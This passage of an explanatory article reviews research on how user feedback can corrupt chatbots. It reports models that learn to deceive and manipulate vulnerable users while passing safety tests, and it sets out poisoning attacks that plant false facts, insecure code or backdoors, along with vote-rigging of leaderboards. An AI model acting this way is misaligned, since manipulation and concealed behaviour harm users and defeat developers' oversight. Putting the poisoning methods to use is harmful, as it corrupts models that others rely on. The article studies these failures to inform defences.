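which is positive when $q>b/(a+b)$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the harmful answer pays only when $q$ is above one half. A model with no information about its users faces $q=0.02$ every time, so training discourages the harmful answer for everyone. With a reliable cue, $q$ is close to 1 for vulnerable users and close to 0 for the rest, and the highest-scoring policy is to harm the first group and treat the second well.

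The cue can be almost anything. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, their profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for the vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the vulnerable users faster than when their profiles described them as gullible, perhaps because that description had made it more cautious. When the opening situations were identical, the model used the conversation itself to guess which users were vulnerable, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

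Average ratings can rise while a model learns to behave badly towards a few users. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 20 are vulnerable. Before training, 60% of the vulnerable users and 70% of the others give a thumbs-up, or 69.8% overall. After training, the model tells the vulnerable users what they want to hear, and 90% of them give a thumbs-up. If the other users' ratings stay the same, the overall share rises to 70.4%, which would appear in an A/B test as a small improvement.

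General safety tests can miss it too, because their questions lack the cue. Williams and colleagues gave the model trained with 2% vulnerable users two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and its scores did not differ from the original model's. They compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here ordinary training on ratings produced one. So if a model misbehaves with one narrow group, that alone does not show that anyone poisoned the ratings.

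### Repairs that partly failed

The team first tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it only slightly reduced the harm in therapy talk. But it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

A second approach used GPT-4o-mini to read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The team tried giving it a plain instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. Another version used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk customers out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather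 at their destination.

Part of the explanation is that the filter missed subtle manipulation in booking assistance and action advice. In therapy talk and political questions it caught most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that remained. Williams and colleagues suspect that the model extrapolated. If users consistently rate sympathy above a warning, and mild reassurance above sympathy, training may push the model to outright encouragement even though the filter has removed every example of it. A developer would then have to check what behaviour the ratings are pushing the model towards, as well as each individual answer.

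Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the team asked the therapy model to write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong.

### How much the simulations prove

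These experiments show that feedback gaming can emerge, but not how often it does. The booking tool failed every time. In action advice, users who took the harmful step always had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. The simulated raters followed instructions about what to like. Real ratings are noisier, and many vulnerable people never leave one, which could slow the learning considerably.

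Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users rate this way, and the Claude data make it more plausible that such a minority exists. Testing the argument directly would mean repeatedly retraining a chatbot on vulnerable people's reactions and watching whether it harmed them, which would be expensive and hard to justify.

Later work suggests that the result depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the environments and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. In therapy talk, larger models were less likely to single out vulnerable users for harm (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). In action advice and political questions, larger models were more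 likely to do so (0.81 and 0.72).

To find out why, the researchers made action advice more like therapy talk. They gave the chatbot a therapist's role, stated openly which users were vulnerable, and removed the differences in writing style that had previously identified them. The pattern then became closer to that of therapy talk. Larger models appear to be better both at heeding explicit warnings and at exploiting hints, such as a message whose tone invites approval.

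The training method used by Eshuijs and colleagues may also have limited the harm. It compared five answers to the same prompt, so a model could learn only from behaviour it already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues searched for the extremes across many prompts, which makes rare answers more likely to influence training. But Eshuijs and colleagues also relied on simulated ratings, and a second model agreed poorly with their rater about what users would like. Their models are much smaller and older than today's leading ones, so the effect of scale is uncertain.

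### Whether personalisation makes it worse

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, because one default cannot suit 500 million people. This should help a user who dislikes flattery and asks for bluntness. But giving a model information about a user can make it more agreeable, even without further training.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from fictional people, each written to invite inappropriate agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the sender directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile had little effect, and the sender's profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

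Real conversation histories have produced similar results. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 students and compared models' answers to requests for personal advice with and without this context. A memory profile drawn from the chats increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

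The extra agreement may have little to do with the details of a person's profile. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), only 5.5% of sycophantic cases came from questions on which no more than a quarter of the profiles triggered sycophancy. Most came from questions on which most profiles did. This is somewhat at odds with the weak effect of a mismatched profile in the Meta study, though the messages in that study were aimed at particular people, which may explain some of the difference.

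Training a separate adapter on each user's ratings could be riskier, and Williams and colleagues expect it to make feedback gaming worse. An adapter can learn to game a vulnerable user's feedback without learning to identify her as vulnerable, because all the ratings it is trained on are hers. If she gives high ratings to encouragement to gamble, no other users' ratings counteract them.

Other people's ratings could moderate the effect of her own. Suppose she rates encouragement to gamble 0.9 on average, and everyone else rates it 0.2. Her assistant values it at 0.9 if the collaboration level is zero, but at 0.55 if the level is 0.5. Learning from other people can therefore protect her from her own ratings, if theirs are sounder and the model applies them to her. In the experiment where 2% of users were vulnerable, most ratings favoured sound advice, but the model had learned to identify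 the people who rated differently and gave them something else.

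## How one account can change the model for everyone

Honest ratings can make a model worse by accident, and a dishonest user could try to do so deliberately. Developers have had three reasons to think she would have little effect. Her few ratings would be outnumbered by millions of others. Preference tuning seemed to change a model's tone, style and caution but not its knowledge. And she could rate only what the model wrote, so she could not add her own words to the training data.

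Hillel and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested these assumptions in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026). A few hundred ratings changed which facts a small model picked in multiple-choice tests and how it wrote code. The attack was much weaker when the model answered factual questions in its own words.

### Why the model must be undecided

Suppose an attacker wants a model to state that an invented animal, the wag, lives in African jungles. If she asks what a wag is, the model will probably reply that it knows of no such animal, so she will have no false answer to reward. She could instead tell the model to repeat the false sentence. It would almost certainly do so, but a thumbs-up for such a predictable response teaches the model almost nothing.

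This follows from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. Treat each possible response to a prompt as one option with a score $z$, known as a logit. The probability of response $y$, and its logarithm, are

$$p_y=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},\qquad \log p_y=z_y-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

KTO, the method for single ratings, changes the model by way of $\log p_y$. Differentiating with respect to the response's own logit gives

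$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y}=1-\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}=1-p_y$$

Ignoring factors that are the same for every prompt at the start of training, a thumbs-up raises the score of a response with probability $p$ by $1-p$. The increase is 0.5 for a response with probability 0.5 and only 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. It is 0.999 for a response with probability 0.001, but the attacker would have to ask about 1,000 times to see that response once. If she asks once, and presses thumbs-up only when the false answer appears, the expected increase is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half.

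DPO, which trains on pairs of responses, uses the difference between their log-probabilities. That difference equals $z_w-z_l$, so the push does not shrink as the preferred response becomes more likely. But the attacker needs the model to produce both the true answer and the false one. If those are the only two options, two samples include one of each with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is also highest at $p=1/2$.

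Hillel and colleagues also describe their attack prompts as ones for which $r_\theta$, the log-probability gained since training began, is near zero. But before training, $r_\theta$ is zero for every response to every prompt, so the factor $1-p$ can explain why some prompts work better than others, while $r_\theta$ cannot.

Users cannot write the model's responses, but their prompts can supply nearly all the words. The attack therefore uses prompts that give the model a true and a false statement and ask it to pick one at random. The attacker rates the false one up and the true one down. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of 150 responses to such prompts. Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, which each have 7 billion parameters, gave it in 47% and 68% of responses, respectively.

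What the model learns from the attacker must also affect its answers to other people's questions. In one version of the attack, the attacker included in the prompt the question they expected ordinary users to ask, so that training would link the false statement to that question as well as to the contrived choice.

### Results with 2,000 examples

The main experiments used Zephyr and a training set of 2,000 rated responses. Of these, 1,800 came from a public feedback dataset and 200 from the attack. A script assembled the attack examples, without anyone rating live answers. The tests with GPT-5 and the smaller models suggest that a patient user could have collected 200 such examples in a week, at about 29 conversations a day.

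The team first gave the attacker more power than any user has, by putting ordinary questions with false answers directly into the training set and marking the answers as good. The trained model chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model new "facts", and a developer who checks only general ability will not notice.

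Next, the team restricted the attacker to prompts and ratings. This table gives the share of answers in which the model took the attacker's side:

| What the attacker tried to plant | Training method | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | KTO | From 5% to 51%, or to 65% with the expected question in the prompt | No effect at this size |
| False financial news | KTO | From 34% to 80.7% | No effect at this size |
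| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals | DPO | 11% | 5% |

The multiple-choice questions offered two statements, so a model that picked at random would choose the false one 50% of the time. After the simpler attack, the model chose it 51% of the time, which means it had lost its preference for the truth without gaining one for the falsehood. The version that reached 65% gave the model some preference for the falsehood. The news attack worked best, but it started with an advantage, because the untrained model already chose the false headline a third of the time.

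To test whether honest ratings dilute dishonest ones, the team varied the amounts of both in the news experiment. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The rate was only 7.7 percentage points higher in the original experiment, which used twice as many poisoned examples and less than a fifth as many clean ones.

The code attack is the most worrying of the four because it worked in open-ended answers. The attacker rewarded programs that skip a routine check on whether they are connected to the genuine server. Such a program runs normally, so a programmer who tests only whether it works would not find the flaw, but anyone who intercepts the connection can read or alter the data. After training on 200 poisoned examples, the model included the flaw in 60% of its solutions when asked for programs that connect to a server.

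### Where the attack was weak

The planted facts rarely appeared in answers to open questions, which are what people usually ask a chatbot. Hillel and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned. Even after the largest of these attacks, with 2,000 poisoned examples, the models went back to their original answers about invented animals and financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, false content appeared in 16% of open answers, but half of the examples were poisoned, and no single account is likely to supply half of a developer's feedback.

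The team's explanation is that making an existing behaviour more common is easier than overturning something a model has already learned. Zephyr's training data presumably included plenty of code that skips the server check, so the ratings only had to make skipping it the default. To get the model to describe wags as real, the ratings had to overturn its usual answer that no such animal exists.

The design of the attack may also play a part. When the prompt already contains both statements, the model only has to choose between them at the first word where they differ. After that it is copying, so each further word is nearly certain and $1-p$ is close to zero. Most of the training signal would then concern which of two visible statements to choose. A multiple-choice test requires the same kind of choice, while an open question provides no statements to choose between.

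The DPO results were weaker still. The team describes them as comparable to the KTO results and concludes that the vulnerability does not depend on the training method. But 11% and 5% are far below 65%, and the 11% was up from a starting rate of about 5%. The experiment shows that DPO does not completely block the attack, but it does not show whether DPO resists it better or merely needed different settings.

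In the abstract for the version presented at ICLR, Hillel and colleagues say that one user can cause "persistent, system-wide changes". Here "system-wide" means that the changes alter shared weights, and "persistent" means that the model gives the false answer even outside the prompt used to plant it. The team did not test whether further training on honest feedback would make the effect fade.

The researchers also did not attack a commercial service. They used open models because they could not examine the safeguards that companies build around their own models, and they contacted major providers about the problem. Every poisoned rating entered the training set and trained the model directly, without the selection of ratings and the reward models that stood between users' reactions and Meta's chatbot.

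### Attackers with more control

A reward model can keep some of the damage from dishonest ratings from reaching the finished model. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The annotator is trying to create a backdoor, so that the finished model complies with any harmful request containing the trigger. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering an existing dataset of about 42,500 comparisons.

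The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before the attack, it ranked the safer answer higher in 73% of test comparisons with the trigger. After the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons), that fell to 43%. But the chatbot trained with this reward model stayed safe, and the backdoor appeared in it only when about 5% of the data was poisoned. For a backdoor covering only requests about murder, 3% was enough.

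Rando and Tramèr suggest that this training is robust because it has to cope with honest annotators who often disagree. The attacker can also mislabel answers only in the first stage, which trains the reward model. In the second stage, the reward model grades the chatbot's answers. The attack depended on the developer using her prompts in both stages and not checking her labels. The tests used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the 5% figure is a historical result and can't be taken as a safety margin for current models.

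An attacker who can see and edit the whole dataset can choose to change the labels that will most affect the model. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer, which would raise costs where companies charge by the token. They took comparisons where the shorter answer was preferred, kept those where a clean reward model gave the two answers similar quality scores, and flipped the labels with the largest gaps in length. Flipping 5% of the labels this way made 73% of the model's answers longer than those of a clean model. When the 5% were instead chosen at random from comparisons where the shorter answer was preferred, 57% of the answers were longer.

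Choosing the comparisons carefully also hid the attack better. Random flipping raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, while targeted flipping raised it only to 9.9%. An ordinary user cannot search a company's dataset for suitable comparisons, but an employee of the company or its labelling contractor might be able to.

Other researchers let the attacker write the answers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), outsiders contribute training examples with both an input and an output. In *PoisonBench* (2024), Fu, Sharma and colleagues rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of a preference dataset to mention a brand or a political subject, and paired these answers with a common phrase as the trigger. They then trained 21 open models with DPO.

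The results varied widely between models. With the trigger present, the planted names appeared 82 percentage points more often in one model with 14 billion parameters, but less than one point more often in another with 9 billion. Vulnerability did not depend consistently on size, as the rate rose by 67 points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and by 12 in the 13-billion-parameter version. So a model trained with DPO can learn a great deal from poisoned data when the attacker writes the response. The DPO effects in the MIT study may have been small partly because the attacker had to get the model to produce the response.

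Some attacks don't need ratings. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that malicious users supply only prompts, which the developer then uses in training. The prompts draw out toxic answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. With such prompts making up 1% of the data, the trained model's toxicity score was up to twice as high when a chosen trigger word appeared. A company that ignores ratings but trains on its users' prompts would still be exposed to this attack.

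### What the theory says

Researchers have studied mathematically how many bad labels an attacker needs for preference poisoning. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) examines an attacker who flips labels in a dataset used for DPO. It assumes a simplified model in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features, and the model's parameters $\theta$ determine how much each feature counts.

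Let $\Delta\psi$ be the difference between the features of two responses, and let the label $o$ be $+1$ if the rater preferred the first and $-1$ if she preferred the second. The DPO loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(ou)$, where $u=\beta\,\Delta\psi\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. Its gradient is $-o\beta\,\Delta\psi\,\sigma(-ou)$. Flipping the label turns the gradient into $o\beta\,\Delta\psi\,\sigma(ou)$, so the change is

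$$o\beta\,\Delta\psi\,\big[\sigma(ou)+\sigma(-ou)\big]=o\beta\,\Delta\psi$$

because $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$. The parameters have dropped out. A flipped label therefore shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training, and the attacker can add up the effects of her flips in advance.

The same result gives a lower bound on the number of flips an attacker needs. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean data's loss at the parameters she wants. Its size measures how strongly clean training would pull the model away from those parameters. In this simplified model, each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so she needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ is 20, she needs at least 100. The true number may be much higher, and some targets are impossible, because she can only flip existing comparisons and their effects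 may not add up to the shift she needs.

The pull comes from the clean data, so it grows with the number of comparisons that contradict the attacker. Comparisons on unrelated subjects don't add to it, because they share no features with the change she wants.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves upper limits on how many new comparisons an attacker needs to add. These limits rise in proportion to the amount of clean data. An upper limit is a number that would be enough, and the attacker may need fewer, so the result doesn't support Yang and colleagues' reading that an attacker must add more poison as the dataset grows. The corresponding lower limit for DPO falls as clean data are added, and for a large dataset it is below zero and so rules nothing out. The theory is therefore compatible with attacks that need only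 a small, fixed number of examples.

Nika and colleagues also compared DPO with training through a reward model. The further the attacker's target lies from the reference model, the more strongly DPO tends to keep the trained model near the reference. This does not necessarily explain the weak DPO results in the MIT study, which compared DPO with KTO and did not use a reward model. The theorems also assume an attacker who knows the whole training set-up and can find a response with almost any desired features.

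### Whether the count or the share matters

If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, a popular service is safe from one user, because 1% of ten million ratings is 100,000, too many for one person to submit. If the attack needs a fixed number of ratings, growth doesn't protect the service, and may make it easier to attack because more people can contribute.

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.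 Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage that is closer to learning from ratings. The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the switch to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, making the dataset 100 times larger raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from about 30 to about 34. Other curves would also fit the data, as Souly and colleagues point out, but the effect of dataset size was clearly small.

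These attackers wrote the training text themselves, and their trigger was made of nonsense words that no ordinary example contains. The model learns nothing from clean data about what to do after such a phrase, so adding more clean data does little to weaken the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their finding that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Those examples all pushed the model in one direction, while the clean ones were mostly about something else.

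A simple calculation shows when the share becomes important. Suppose each of $N_p$ poisoned examples pushes a false answer up by one unit, and $N_c$ clean examples push it down by $c$ units on average. Ignoring the way these pushes change during training, the total is

$$N_p-cN_c$$

With 100 poisoned and 10,000 clean examples, the total is 100 if no clean example covers the subject. If 2% of them do, and each pushes the answer down by one unit, $c$ is 0.02 and the total is −100. In that case, more clean data helps as long as it keeps covering the subject. The relevant share is the attacker's share of the ratings on that subject, and a single account can easily supply most of the ratings on an obscure subject.

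Poisoned examples also count only if the model trains on them. If a developer draws one million conversations at random from 100 million, an attacker who has rated 200 can expect two of them to be included. If the pool doubles and the training set stays the same size, she can expect one. Her share of the pool therefore matters again when selection is random. Favouring rare reactions, as Meta did with hearts, instead makes her conversations more likely to be selected if she gives those reactions freely.

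Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. When they poisoned 3% of their data and trained the chatbot on it twice, the backdoor appeared but was weaker than after a single pass with 5% poisoned, even though the model encountered poisoned prompts more often (about 2,550 times, compared with about 2,130). But the second pass repeated the same prompts, and the model may learn less from repeats than from new ones. They also kept the dataset the same size, so a larger share always meant more distinct poisoned examples. Fu and colleagues reported that the effect of their attack depended on the poisoned share, but they too described it for datasets of fixed size. Only experiments that vary the amount of clean data independently, as Souly and colleagues and the MIT team did, can separate the effect of the share from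 that of the number of poisoned examples.

The timing of poisoned examples matters as well as their number. When Souly and colleagues put all of them at the start of the Llama model's fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor almost disappeared. Training aimed at the planted behaviour weakened it far more quickly. They took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned to switch to German and trained them to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and none of them needed to contain the trigger.

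A developer could use this only after noticing what the attacker had planted. Ordinary feedback might also remove a falsehood, though more slowly, if the service retrains often. The attacker would then have to keep submitting ratings, from one account or several.

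## Coordinated groups and honest minorities

An attacker with one account can submit only a limited number of ratings before she stands out. *Coordinated abuse* is feedback poisoning by several accounts following a common plan. The accounts may belong to many people, or one person may register them all, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

A group can supply more ratings than one user. The 200 poisoned examples in the MIT experiment would have taken one user a week, but 200 accounts could each supply one in a single conversation. People in a group also word their prompts differently, so a filter for duplicates misses the prompts.

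The group's ratings also look like independent agreement. Suppose honest raters judge an answer correctly 70% of the time. If ten of them independently approve it, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. If all ten accounts belong to one honest person, the factor is only 2.3. If that person is an attacker, the ratings provide no evidence about the answer's quality.

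### How sparse ratings magnify a group

In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) counted the reactions to 9,197 messages from the largest version of Meta's chatbot soon after its launch. Users liked 4.0% of the messages and disliked about 3%, so about 93% received no rating.

Suppose that a group receives a share $g$ of the chatbot's messages and rates every one, while other users rate a share $h$ of theirs. The group then supplies this share of all ratings:

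$$\frac{g}{g+(1-g)h}$$

When $g$ is 1% and $h$ is 7%, the group supplies 12.6% of the ratings. Other users like 4% of messages, so if the group gives only likes, it supplies 20% of all likes. Users of Meta's later chatbot gave hearts at a rate of 0.1%, and at that rate the same group would supply 91% of the hearts.

Shuster and colleagues checked how reliable users' ratings were by asking crowdworkers to judge some of the same messages from a smaller version of the chatbot. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The team counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which made disagreement with likes more common. They planned to investigate whether adversarial users explained the remaining disagreement, but ordinary differences in taste could also explain it.

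### What happened to Tay

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that imitated a young American, is the best-known case of a group attacking a chatbot that was meant to learn from its users. Microsoft launched it on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and the company took it offline.

Many of Tay's worst tweets involved no learning. CNN reported that users could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and it would post whatever they wrote. According to Zeus News, many of the nastiest of its more than 96,000 tweets were copied this way. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) at first suspected that Tay had reused the planted text in later conversations, but a search for examples found none. Trolls had instead shared screenshots of the repeated text.

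Other offensive replies did not simply copy what users wrote. Users tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements, and when one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay brought up Hitler unprompted. Tay may have learned such replies from users, but they could also have come from the public data Microsoft used to build it. When Tay agreed with a hateful message, it may only have been responding to the current conversation.

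Microsoft intended Tay to learn. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. That describes storing information about each user, rather than updating weights shared by all users. Once the trouble began, the company told Snopes (2016) that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson who blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which fits abuse of the repeat command at least as well as it fits learning.

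Microsoft admitted a "critical oversight" but did not disclose how many accounts took part, whether Tay's repeat command was built in or learned, or whether users' messages had changed any shared weights. Without these details, Tay is poor evidence about feedback poisoning, though it strongly supports the claim that a crowd can quickly find a weakness and spread word of it.

### Meta's study of trolls

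Meta's researchers later tested how well a developer could filter out such users. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a test in which users submit chat messages and label each one safe or unsafe. A small classifier learns from these labels to recognise unsafe messages.

Each experiment used about 200 training messages, roughly ten per user. In the experiments with trolls, half the users were trolls. The messages were real, but the team simulated the trolls by changing the labels, so it knew exactly which labels were wrong.

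The filters first divided the data into parts. For each part, the team trained a classifier on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels. The *example filter* removed every example whose label contradicted the prediction. The *user filter* removed all the data from any user whose labels contradicted the predictions too often. The *combined filter* removed all the data from the worst users, then removed the remaining contradicted examples.

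This table gives the final classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The rate counts safe and unsafe messages equally, so a classifier that labelled everything safe would have a 50% error rate. The perfect filter removed all the trolls' bad data, which is possible only in a simulation.

| Type of troll | What the troll submits | No filter | Example filter | User filter | Combined filter | Perfect filter |
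|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Honest users only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Ordinary troll | Ordinary messages with 80% of labels reversed | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master troll | Hard-to-classify messages with 80% of labels reversed | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary messages with 80% of labels chosen at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe troll | Mixed messages, all labelled safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
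| Unsafe troll | Mixed messages, all labelled unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight troll | Only disguised abuse, all labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter did best, or tied for best, against every type of troll except the gaslight troll. One contradicted label may be the classifier's mistake, but several from the same person suggest a troll. Removing all of that person's data can discard correct labels, since an ordinary troll labels 20% of messages correctly.

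When there were no trolls, the filter still removed some good data from honest users, and the error rose from 4% to 5%. A gentler method, which scored each example partly on its user's other examples, left the error at 4% but was weaker against most trolls.

### Why the filter failed against disguised abuse

Gaslight trolls submit abuse that contains no obvious insults and label it safe. The combined filter raised the error from 21% to 28%.

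About 10% of the messages in the original data were unsafe. A training set with 100 messages from honest users therefore contains about ten unsafe ones, correctly labelled, while the trolls add 100 unsafe messages labelled safe. About 91% of the unsafe messages in the set have the wrong label. A classifier trained on this data can learn that unsafe messages are usually safe. Its predictions then agree with the trolls' labels and contradict those of honest users who reported abuse, so the filter removes some of the few unsafe messages that were labelled correctly.

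Ju and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation, that the labels were badly unbalanced and nobody had submitted disguised abuse with the correct label. The example filter's results support this explanation. Only 29% of what the filter removed was troll data, and it caught 12% of the troll data.

The explanation is incomplete, though, because the loss of honest reports cannot account for the user filter's result. That filter removed only troll data, and 63% of it, yet the error rose to 38%.

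The filters had a better starting point against ordinary trolls because 60% of all labels were correct. Honest users made up half the pool and labelled everything correctly, while the trolls labelled 20% of their messages correctly. The classifier therefore learned mostly from correct labels and could identify many of the incorrect ones. Its predictions follow the majority of labels on each kind of message, whether or not that majority is honest.

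SafetyMix is a small test from 2022, and half of all users is a very high share for trolls. But the weakness doesn't require that share, because a much smaller group could dominate one kind of message that few others submit.

Ju and colleagues also tried a version of their approach on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users. Considering a person's other messages identified low-quality ones better than judging each message alone. But the quality labels came from crowdworkers who were asked whether each message was a good response. In a related sample of users' messages, crowdworkers judged 31% to be bad, and most of those were off-topic or nonsensical rather than rude. A filter trained on such labels might remove confused users as well as hostile ones.

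### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Public leaderboards provide better measurements of how many votes a group needs. On Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO also uses. A vote affects a model's rank but not its weights.

A high rank is good publicity, and people also bet on the rankings. Struct lists $135,000 of trading in one 2025 market on whether Meta would have the top model. An anonymous forum user claimed to have profited from such markets by rigging votes, but the site's operators disputed the claim. The studies described here simulated their attacks using past votes and did not affect the live rankings.

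To promote a particular model, an attacker must first recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple classifiers that did this with more than 95% accuracy for most models, given suitable prompts. They then simulated an attacker who votes only when the chosen model appears:

| Model | Change in rank | Rigged votes | Prompts submitted |
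|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version) | From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Low-ranked models are easier to move in the rankings because they have fewer votes. An attacker has to submit many more prompts than votes because the site chooses which two models to compare, and the attacker's favourite is rarely one of them.

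Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting on pairs that don't include it. If model A is just behind model B, a vote for model C over B lowers B's score and helps A overtake it. With 20,000 new votes, voting only on pairs with the chosen model raised it by about four places on average, while rigging every vote raised it by about ten. The model still rose five or six places when it never appeared in the pairs at all. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, although most of their experiments used thousands.

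*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) tested these attacks on about 100,000 votes for 55 models. Many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 rigged votes (2% of the total), and one rose 20 places with at most 10,000. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. At that rate, 2,000 rigged votes would correspond to about 100,000 on the site's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes.

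Poisoning a model can take a nearly constant number of examples, even as the training data grows. On a leaderboard, however, almost every honest vote helps determine the same set of scores and so weakens the effect of rigged votes.

Rankings can still be fragile when the leading models are close. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top-ranked model by removing two of 57,477 votes. An attacker cannot remove other people's votes, but a site's own filter could change the winner by discarding a few honest ones.

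### Defences against many accounts

Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

$$\lceil N/m\rceil\,c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of actions the attacker needs, and $m$ is the number each account can perform before the site blocks it. The three costs are those of obtaining an account, performing an action and building the classifier that recognises the chosen model. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the whole attack costs about $440.

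With a limit of 100 prompts per account, an attacker who needs 45,000 prompts would need 450 accounts. Each account would cost more if the site also required a login tied to a phone number or social media profile. The team estimates that rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per action, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts, because the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each prompt.

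The last figure may be too high. Min and colleagues trained one classifier on many prompts and tested it on answers from Chatbot Arena. It correctly identified the model behind 161 of 180 answers to prompts it had not seen. An attacker with such a classifier could use a new prompt each time at little extra cost.

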